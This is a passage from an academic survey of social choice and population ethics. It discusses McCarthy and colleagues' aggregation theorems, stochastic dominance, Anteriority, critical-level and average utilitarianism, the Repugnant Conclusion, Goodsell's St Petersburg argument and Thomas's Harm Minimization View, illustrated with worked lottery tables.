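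This argument is appealing for utilitarians, who have more obvious reasons to accept Pareto than to accept an axiom about mixing gambles. But anyone who rejects independence must give up either Full Pareto or Two-Stage Anonymity. McCarthy and colleagues keep Two-Stage Anonymity. They mention, but do not develop, the alternative of keeping Full Pareto and looking for a weaker principle of impartiality that still makes society indifferent to fair chances. Ann's coin toss suggests that this alternative deserves attention, because if the toss really is better for Ann, and Bob's prospect is the same either way, it is hard to say on whose behalf we should object to it.

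### Dominance

One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good. The squaring rule, like nearly every rival to expected utility theory, requires people to prefer a dominating lottery. But the ranking it implies for society violates this requirement.

Let G be a coin toss that yields (1, 1, 1, 1) on heads and (5, 0, 0, 0) on tails, and let H yield (5, 0, 1, 1) on heads and (1, 1, 0, 0) on tails. By the scores above, G has the better result whichever way the coin lands. But the first person has an even chance of 1 or 5 under both G and H, and each of the others has an even chance of 1 or 0. Anteriority therefore implies that G and H are equally good.

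Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, uses the same pattern against Buchak, whose argument concerns distributions without risk. When a policy's results are uncertain, we have to decide how to combine the weights for rank with the weights for risk. If we score each possible distribution and then apply the risk weights, we sometimes favor a policy that is worse for everyone. If we score each person's prospect and then apply the rank weights, we sometimes favor a policy that has worse results in every state of the world. Nebel argues that an observer behind the veil would instead treat uncertainty about who they are and uncertainty about the world as a single gamble. This method ranks lotteries by their averaged prospects, and it can make both mistakes at once. In the following case, which uses weights equivalent to the squaring rule, each lottery depends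 on a fair coin, and each pair of numbers gives Cat's welfare and then Dan's.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Score of the result (heads, tails) | Score for each person (Cat, Dan) | Score of the averaged prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| L_2 | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| L_3 | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Ranking the options by averaged prospects puts L_3 first, even though L_1 has a better result than L_3 whichever way the coin lands and L_2 is better than L_3 for both Cat and Dan. This is more awkward for Buchak, who wants policies to be justifiable to each person, than for McCarthy and colleagues, whose theorem permits rank-dependent rankings without recommending them.

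Their own result on dominance, Theorem 5.3, assumes that society's ranking is quasi utilitarian for every finite population, that every distribution is available, and that the prospects and lotteries are all those with finitely many possible results. It also assumes a technical condition on measurability and that the individual preorder is complete and strongly continuous. Strong continuity means that if every prospect in a sequence is at least as good as Q, and the probabilities converge to those of P, then P is at least as good as Q, and the same holds with "at most". Under these conditions, society respects stochastic dominance exactly when the individual preorder satisfies expected utility theory, in which case society ranks lotteries by expected total utility.

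Many people who reject independence still treat respect for dominance as a basic requirement of rationality, and many also think that society should be as rational as its members. The theorem implies that, under these conditions, they cannot hold both views and remain quasi utilitarians. They can exempt society from the requirement, but the example of G and H shows that society would then be indifferent between two lotteries even when one is sure to turn out better.

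Fleurbaey's 2009 theorem also used a dominance condition, together with strong Pareto, anonymity, a complete social ranking and expected utility for individuals. Theorem 5.3 derives expected utility for individuals instead of assuming it, but requires continuity and populations of every size. If we assume expected utility for individuals, as Fleurbaey did, Theorem 4.4 gives the same sum without a dominance condition, and with Anteriority and Reduction to Prospects in place of strong Pareto.

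Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, start from dominance and do not assume a complete ranking of prospects for individuals. Their theorem for a fixed population of at least three people assumes that society prefers one lottery to another if it is better in every state of the world, or if it gives somebody a stochastically dominating prospect and nobody a worse one. They also assume that society can compare any two riskless outcomes, that this ranking is continuous, and an axiom they call Compensation. Under this axiom, every outcome is exactly as good as some outcome in which one chosen person has some level of welfare and everyone else is at zero.

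The proof begins with the coin tosses. If unaffected people could reverse a verdict, we could build a pair like G and H, so the ranking of outcomes must be separable. A theorem by Gérard Debreu then turns separability and continuity into a sum over people. The remaining task is to show that society also adds across states of the world. Gustafsson and colleagues illustrate this with two people and a fair coin, where each step leads to an equally good lottery:

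| Step | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x, y | w, z |
| Concentrate each outcome on one person | x + y, 0 | 0, w + z |
| Exchange Bob's results on heads and tails | x + y, w + z | 0, 0 |
| Concentrate the heads outcome on Ann | x + y + w + z, 0 | 0, 0 |

The exchange is allowed because it doesn't change Bob's prospect. Only the grand total matters, so society maximises an expected sum. With an added axiom of impartiality, this sum is a sum of φ(u_i), where u_i is person i's welfare and φ is some continuous increasing function. The premises don't require φ to be a straight line, so Sen's question about whether the sum is a sum of welfare is still open.

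This derivation needs neither Two-Stage Anonymity nor any prior view of how people should rank gambles, but it requires completeness and continuity for outcomes without risk, which Theorem 2.2 does not. Compensation is also a substantial assumption. It immediately excludes maximin, because when everyone else is at zero, no gain for one person can raise the minimum above zero.

Total utility may still matter even if we give up both independence and dominance for society. Many rules that violate independence behave like expected utility for small changes in a prospect, much as a curve looks straight from close up. The economist Mark Machina used this fact in 1982. By Theorem 5.5, if the individual preorder behaves this way, society ranks small changes to a lottery approximately by expected total utility, although the utility function can depend on the starting lottery.

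### Whether the result is still utilitarian

If we set risk aside and hold the population fixed, quasi utilitarianism is consistent with every anonymous ranking of distributions, including maximin, leximin and rankings that favour the best off (Proposition 6.1). This is because the averaged prospect of a distribution records what share of people are in each welfare state, so we can let the individual preorder rank these prospects in the same way we want society to rank the distributions.

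One may fairly object that Theorem 2.2 generalises Rawls as much as Harsanyi, so it is odd to name its rankings after utilitarianism. McCarthy and colleagues reply that utilitarians and egalitarians differ only under risk. Even a quasi utilitarian who ranks distributions by maximin is indifferent between L_U, L_F and L_E. They justify the name by this indifference, together with anonymity and Reduction to Prospects. They add "quasi" because the rankings may violate Pareto and separability and may not be based on a well-behaved sum. They recommend reserving "utilitarian" for rankings based on an individual preorder that satisfies strong independence.

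This recommendation seems right, but even with strong independence, the word "utilitarian" includes a wide range of views. Leximin satisfies strong independence, so it is utilitarian by this definition, although few utilitarians would recognise it as their view.

The theorem allows the maximin ranking that Rawls favoured, but only together with a link between personal risk and social distribution that he distrusted. In a population of a million, maximin ranks a guarantee of level 2 for everyone above a distribution in which one person has 1 and all the others have 100. A quasi utilitarian who accepts this must also say that a guarantee of 2 is better for a single person than a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of 1 and otherwise 100. Rawls, as Nebel recalls, warned against adopting for society the principle of rational choice for one person.

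Rawlsians still dispute this link. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that Buchak is not justified in assuming that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. This objection does not apply to Theorem 2.2, where the equal chances follow from the axioms.

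## Populations of different sizes

Many decisions affect who will exist as well as how well off people will be, so we also need to compare populations of different sizes. McCarthy and colleagues do this by adding Ω (Omega), which stands for a person's nonexistence, to the set of welfare states. If Ann exists in state x and Bob never exists, the distribution is (x, Ω).

There are now infinitely many possible people, but the people who might exist under any one lottery must belong to some finite group. Without this limit, Anteriority gives bad results. Suppose we pick one person at random from a continuum of possible people and create only that person, in a good state. Each possible person has probability zero of existing, so each has the same prospect as in an empty world. Anteriority would then imply that the lottery is exactly as good as an empty world, even though it is certain to produce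 someone with a good life.

Anteriority and Two-Stage Anonymity are otherwise unchanged. Reduction to Prospects now applies to every finite group. If it is certain that all the group's members will have the same fate (which may be nonexistence) and that nobody else will exist, the social preorder ranks lotteries as the individual preorder ranks the prospects the members share.

### Theorem 3.5 and Omega Independence

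To compare L with L′, take any finite pool of possible people that includes everyone who might exist under either lottery, and average the prospects over that pool. By Theorem 3.5, at most one social preorder satisfies the three axioms, and on it L is at least as good as L′ exactly when L's averaged prospect ranks at least as high. For a given pool, the proof is the same as for a fixed population. But this social preorder exists only if the individual preorder satisfies *Omega Independence*. For any prospects P and P′ and any rational α strictly between 0 and 1,

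P is at least as good as P′ ⇔ αP + (1−α)Ω is at least as good as αP′ + (1−α)Ω.

We need this condition because the choice of pool is arbitrary. Suppose that only Ann and Bob might exist under L or L′, and that L's averaged prospect for them is p. If we widen the pool to include Cat and Dan, who will not exist under either lottery, the averaged prospect becomes ½p + ½Ω. In general, widening a pool from m people to n turns p into (m/n)p + (1 − m/n)Ω, where m/n can be any rational number between 0 and 1. Widening the pool doesn't change the lotteries, so it must not change how they compare.

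If we extend the squaring rule from the Allais case by treating nonexistence as welfare level 0, its ranking of two worlds can depend on the size of the pool. Suppose one world is empty and the other contains Ann at level 3 and Bob at −1. With a pool of two, the averaged prospect for the second world is an even chance of 3 or −1, which scores −1 + (1/2)² × 4 = 0, so that world is as good as the empty one. With a pool of four, the prospect is a quarter chance of 3, a half chance of nonexistence and a quarter chance of −1. This scores −1 + (3/4)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 3 = −1/4, so the same world is now worse than the empty one, and no social preorder can rank it both ways.

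McCarthy and colleagues argue that Omega Independence is nevertheless a weak condition. Given any ranking of the prospects on which a person is certain to exist, and any view about how each compares with certain nonexistence, we can extend these judgments to the remaining prospects while satisfying Omega Independence. For the squaring rule, we can score a person's prospect as if they were certain to exist, then multiply by the probability that they do exist. An even chance of 3 or −1 still scores 0, and mixing it with nonexistence no longer changes its score. Someone who follows the Allais pattern can therefore accept Omega Independence, and McCarthy and colleagues think such a person might well do so, since nonexistence differs in kind from being at some level of welfare.

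The condition still rules out some ways of valuing nonexistence. Treating nonexistence as interchangeable with an ordinary prospect, such as a life at level 0, satisfies the condition if the individual preorder satisfies strong independence, but the squaring rule shows that it can violate the condition otherwise. People who reject expected utility theory therefore have fewer ways to value nonexistence than people who accept it.

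Without Omega Independence, no social preorder satisfies all three axioms, so anyone who rejects it can read Theorem 3.5 as an impossibility result. McCarthy and colleagues, who credit a referee with this reading, prefer to read the theorem as an argument for Omega Independence. The case of Cat and Dan supports them, because it is hard to see why adding names to a list of people who won't exist should affect which option is better.

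### What a comparison with nonexistence means

Many people hold that existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing. If existing were better for Ann, never existing would presumably have been worse for her, but then there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for. Many of them also hold that a world containing one person in misery is worse than an empty world. McCarthy and colleagues attribute both views to John Broome and to the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson.

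The two views conflict with Reduction to Prospects if the individual preorder ranks prospects only by how good they are for the person facing them. A life of misery would then be incomparable with Ω, so a world with one miserable person would be incomparable with an empty one.

McCarthy and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming less about what the individual preorder means. When a person is certain to exist, it ranks prospects by how good they are for that person. When the person might not exist, it need only match the impartial ranking of lotteries in which nobody else could exist. Ranking misery below Ω then need only mean that a world with one miserable person is worse than an empty one. This leaves open whether nonexistence would also be better for that person. Others, such as the economist Peter Hammond, would use the ranking of one-person worlds to define what is better for a person,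 so the two could never differ.

With this neutrality, the theorem may no longer derive the social ranking from what is good for individuals when nonexistence is possible, because the ranking of one-person worlds can already be an impartial judgment. The theorem still extends that judgment from one person to any number of people.

### Total, critical-level and average views

The theorem averages prospects over a pool, but it doesn't favour average utilitarianism, the view that the best population has the highest average welfare, because adding nonexistent people to the pool doesn't change the ranking. The resulting population theory depends on how the individual preorder treats Ω, the state of nonexistence.

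If the individual preorder follows expected utility theory and assigns nonexistence the utility c, society ranks lotteries by the expected sum of u − c over everyone who exists. This is *critical-level utilitarianism*, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its utility is above c. Setting the zero of the scale at c turns the formula into expected total utility, but this is total utilitarianism in the usual sense only if a life at that level is also neutral for the person who lives it.

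Other theorems derive sums of this kind from different assumptions. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson extend Harsanyi's theorem to varying populations within the full expected utility framework, assuming that a critical level exists for at least some distributions. Gustafsson and colleagues extend their dominance argument to varying populations and obtain expected total utility. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, describe a population by how many people occupy each possible position, and give three conditions under which a planner ranks populations by a sum of utilities. Theorem 3.5 yields a sum only if we add strong independence.

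A version of average utilitarianism also fits the theorem. Suppose we rank prospects by how good they are given that the person exists, and treat certain nonexistence (Ω) as incomparable with everything else. Society then ranks lotteries by expected total utility divided by expected population size. The ranking of prospects violates strong independence, because a life at level 5 is incomparable with Ω, but mixing each of them equally with a life at level 5 produces equally good prospects.

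The more familiar ways to apply averaging under risk do not fit. Let L be a coin toss. On heads, only Ann exists, at utility 0. On tails, Ann and Bob both exist, each at utility x.

| Formula | Score of L | Score if x = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total utility | x | 12 |
| Expected total utility divided by expected population size | 2x/3 | 8 |
| Expected average utility | x/2 | 6 |
| Each possible person's expected utility if they exist, averaged over those people | 3x/4 | 9 |

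If x = 12, a single person living at level 7 for certain is better than L according to expected average utility but worse according to the other three formulas.

Expected average utility violates Anteriority. Let K differ from L only in that Bob exists on heads instead of tails, so heads gives Ann 0 and Bob x, and tails gives Ann x. Under both L and K, Ann has an even chance of 0 or x, and Bob has an even chance of x or nonexistence. But average utility under K is x/2 on heads and x on tails, so its expected value is 3x/4, compared with x/2 under L. The formula in the last row violates Two-Stage Anonymity. If we replace Ann with Cat on heads, there are three possible people, whose expected utilities if they exist are 0, x and x, so the score falls from 3x/4 to 2x/3.

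Harsanyi applied the veil of ignorance to populations of different sizes and thought it supported average utilitarianism. In the version that follows from Theorem 3.5, the observer has an equal chance of being anyone in the pool, including people who never exist. The observer arrives at the average view in the table's second row if they evaluate prospects only on the assumption that they exist, and at a total or critical-level view if they give nonexistence a utility of its own.

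Even without risk, the theorem excludes some rankings of populations. By Proposition 6.1(ii), a ranking of distributions is consistent with quasi utilitarianism exactly when it satisfies *Scale Invariance*: replacing each person in two distributions with the same number of copies never changes how the distributions compare. This rules out some views on which extra people matter less as the population grows. For example, suppose a view scores a population of n people by multiplying their average welfare by n/(n+1). One person at level 10 scores 5 and three people at level 7 score 5.25, so the larger population is better. If we double both populations, two people at 10 score about 6.7 and six people at 7 score 6, so the smaller population is better. McCarthy and colleagues add that egalitarians might also reject Scale Invariance, because it isn't clear how the value of equality changes with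 population size.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Derek Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* is the claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. A quasi utilitarian can compare m people with excellent lives to a larger number, n, whose lives are barely worth living, by using a pool of n people. The larger population's averaged prospect is a life barely worth living for certain. The smaller population's is an m/n chance of an excellent life, and otherwise nonexistence. The Repugnant Conclusion is true if, for some value of m/n, the certain life is better than the gamble.

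If an excellent life has utility 100, a life barely worth living has 1 and nonexistence has 0, the certain life is better whenever m/n is below 1/100. A total utilitarian must therefore accept the conclusion. In *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Nebel argues for it from a similar choice between gambles for one person. The argument adapts Parfit's mere addition paradox, in which we first add people whose lives are worth living and then even out everyone's welfare. Nebel finds that some solutions to Parfit's paradox do not extend plausibly to the one-person version. Quasi utilitarians can't treat the two versions differently, since their ranking of populations must match their ranking of gambles.

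Critical-level utilitarians can avoid the conclusion by setting the critical level above 1. But if that level is 5, adding fourteen people at level 1 lowers the value of the world by 56, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by 55. So on this view it is worse to add fourteen people whose lives are worth living than one who suffers terribly. Average utilitarians also avoid the conclusion, but they must say that adding people at −50 improves a world whose average is −100.

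*Lexical* views instead give excellent lives strict priority over lives barely worth living. Suppose an excellent life has utility (1, 0), a life barely worth living has (0, 1) and nonexistence has (0, 0), where the second numbers matter only if the first are equal. A chance α > 0 of an excellent life then has utility (α, 0), which is greater than (0, 1) however small α is. One excellent life is therefore better than any number of lives barely worth living, although adding each of those lives still makes the world better.

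The drawback is that continuity fails. We must prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of an excellent life, with nonexistence otherwise, to the certainty of a life barely worth living. There must also be a point between these two kinds of life where no number of slightly worse lives can make up for a tiny loss of quality. Suppose instead that quality declines from excellent to barely worth living in many tiny steps, and that at each step some number of the slightly worse lives would be better than one of the slightly better lives. By Scale Invariance, we could then multiply these numbers together and arrive at the Repugnant Conclusion.

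*Neutral-range* views make some lives incomparable with nonexistence. In an example by McCarthy and colleagues, a life at welfare level w has two utilities, w + 10 and w − 10, and nonexistence has (0, 0). One option is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both. A life barely worth living, at level 1, gets (11, −9), so it is neither better nor worse than nonexistence. An excellent life, at level 100, gets (110, 90). The totals are (110m, 90m) for m excellent lives and (11n, −9n) for n lives barely worth living. The excellent lives always have the higher second total, and their first total is at least as high if n ≤ 10m. In that case they are better, and otherwise the two populations are incomparable.

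This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in a limited sense. Eleven million lives barely worth living are neither better nor worse than a million excellent ones. Incomparability also means that a harmful change may no longer make things worse once we add a life, even if adding that life would not itself improve the world. For example, lowering Ann's welfare by 5 makes things worse. But if we also create Bob at level 1, the totals change by (6, −14), so the result is incomparable with leaving things as they were.

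*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines two principles about lotteries that the neutral-range view above cannot jointly satisfy. The first is that a lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of it is better than some possible outcome of the other. The second is a weak Pareto principle, on which a lottery is better if it gives some people stochastically dominating prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Suppose that in lottery X, Ann and Bob both exist at level 2 if a coin lands heads, and neither exists if it lands tails. In lottery Y, only Ann exists on heads and only Bob on tails, in each case at level 1. Each person has an even chance of existing in both lotteries and is better off in X if they exist, so X is better by Pareto. X also has higher expected total utility, (12, −8) against (11, −9). But the possible totals in X are (24, −16)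 and (0, 0), and both are incomparable with (11, −9), the total for every outcome of Y, so X cannot be better under the first principle.

This view satisfies strong independence, so it implies Pareto, and its defenders must deny the principle about outcomes. They can say that a lottery may be better overall even though none of its results is better than any result of the alternative, but this is awkward to tell somebody deciding what to bring about. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, start by assuming that society ranks populations by expected utility on several scales at once, and study which kinds of incompleteness remain possible.

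### A St Petersburg argument against Anteriority

In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every toss. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, uses a similar series of tosses to argue that Anteriority is false. Goodsell compares four lotteries that create people from two endless lists of possible people, red and blue. Everyone created has the same welfare level, one at which adding two people makes the world better or worse, such as terrible suffering. Each pair of columns continues the pattern with half the probability and twice as many people as the pair before.

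| Lottery | Chance 1/4 | Chance 1/4 | Chance 1/8 | Chance 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 red | 2 red | 4 red | 4 red | … |
| 2 | 2 red | 2 blue | 4 red | 4 blue | … |
| 3 | Nobody | 2 red, 2 blue | Nobody | 4 red, 4 blue | … |
| 4 | Nobody | 4 red | Nobody | 8 red | … |

Lotteries 1 and 2 differ only in who exists, so they are equally good, and the same is true of lotteries 3 and 4. Every possible person has the same chance of existing under lottery 2 as under lottery 3, so by Anteriority they are equally good too. But lottery 1 gives a half chance of two people, a quarter chance of four, an eighth chance of eight and so on, while lottery 4 is the same except that it gives a half chance of nobody instead of two people. If two extra people make the world worse, lottery 4 stochastically dominates lottery 1, so it must be better. Goodsell concludes that we should reject Anteriority,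 since the step from lottery 2 to lottery 3 is the easiest to doubt.

This argument does not apply to Theorem 3.5, which allows only finitely many possible people in each lottery, because these lotteries give infinitely many people a chance of existing. Goodsell calls the restricted principle *Finite Anteriority* and reports that it is consistent with the other premises. The restriction still needs a justification, since any argument for Finite Anteriority that also supports the unrestricted principle must contain a mistake. The random choice from a continuum gives one reason to distrust Anteriority in infinite cases, but in that example nobody had a positive chance of existing, whereas everyone on Goodsell's lists does.

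Goodsell gives a second case, which the restriction does not block because only Ann and Bob exist. Under lottery I, they both get 2 with probability 1/2, both get 4 with probability 1/4, both get 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under lottery II, a fair coin decides which of them gets 2 for certain. The other gets 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, 16 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under both lotteries, each person has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on, so Anteriority makes the lotteries equally good. But the possible totals are 4, 8, 16, … under lottery I and 6, 10, 18, … under lottery II, with the same probabilities, so lottery II dominates lottery I if society ranks outcomes by total welfare.

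The theorem remains consistent, since a quasi utilitarian can treat the two lotteries as equally good and violate dominance. Total utilitarians who also want to respect dominance have a problem, because the expected total is infinite under both lotteries and the usual formula cannot rank them. They can exclude such lotteries or deny that welfare can rise without limit, but limiting the number of possible people is not enough.

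Giving up Anteriority altogether also has a drawback. Goodsell imagines that we can arrange for new people to appear on Jupiter either when new people appear on Saturn or when they do not. The choice is between lotteries 2 and 3, so it does not affect any possible person's prospects. Without Anteriority, one arrangement can still be better than the other, in which case what happens on Saturn is relevant to a decision that affects only Jupiter. Parfit had similarly objected that, on some versions of average utilitarianism, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians affects whether we should have children.

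### Choices that do not form a ranking

Some views about creating people don't yield a preorder at all. According to *the Asymmetry*, we ought not to create people with bad lives, but we are not required to create people with good ones. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, shows how this can lead to a cycle. Suppose that we have three options:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
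|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Ω | Ω |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

One version of the Asymmetry is the *Harm Minimization View*, on which we ought to minimise total harm. A person is harmed if they exist and would have been better off under another available option. On this view, given a choice between 1 and 2, we ought to choose 2, because 1 harms Adam. Given a choice between 2 and 3, we ought to choose 3, because 2 harms Eve and Cain by more than 3 harms Adam. But given a choice between 1 and 3, we ought to choose 1, because 3 harms Adam and 1 harms nobody. No transitive ranking is consistent with all three verdicts, so Theorem 3.5 doesn't apply.

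Thomas adapts the ideas behind the aggregation theorem to determine which options are permissible instead of which are better. The adaptation rests on two principles about when we must treat two choices alike. *Personwise Supervenience* requires this if each person has the same probability, in both choices, of each combination of welfare levels across the options. *Statewise Supervenience* requires it if, in each state of the world, the same number of people have each combination in both choices. These principles play much the same roles as Anteriority and Posterior Anonymity. They lead to the *Supervenience Theorem*, which reduces every choice under uncertainty to a choice without uncertainty, or alternatively to an uncertain choice that affects only one person.

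For example, suppose we can create three people and there are three equally likely states of the world. In each state, two of them have welfare 10 and one has −1, and each person gets −1 in exactly one state. By Statewise Supervenience, we must treat this like creating two people at 10 and one at −1 for certain. But each person also has a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1, which is a good prospect on average. If we may create one person with that prospect, that is some reason to think we may create all three, even though it is certain that one of them will have a bad life. The Harm Minimization View forbids creating the group, because the only harm is to the person at −1. Thomas points out that this view would generally favour human extinction, since some future people will have bad lives however good the other lives are.
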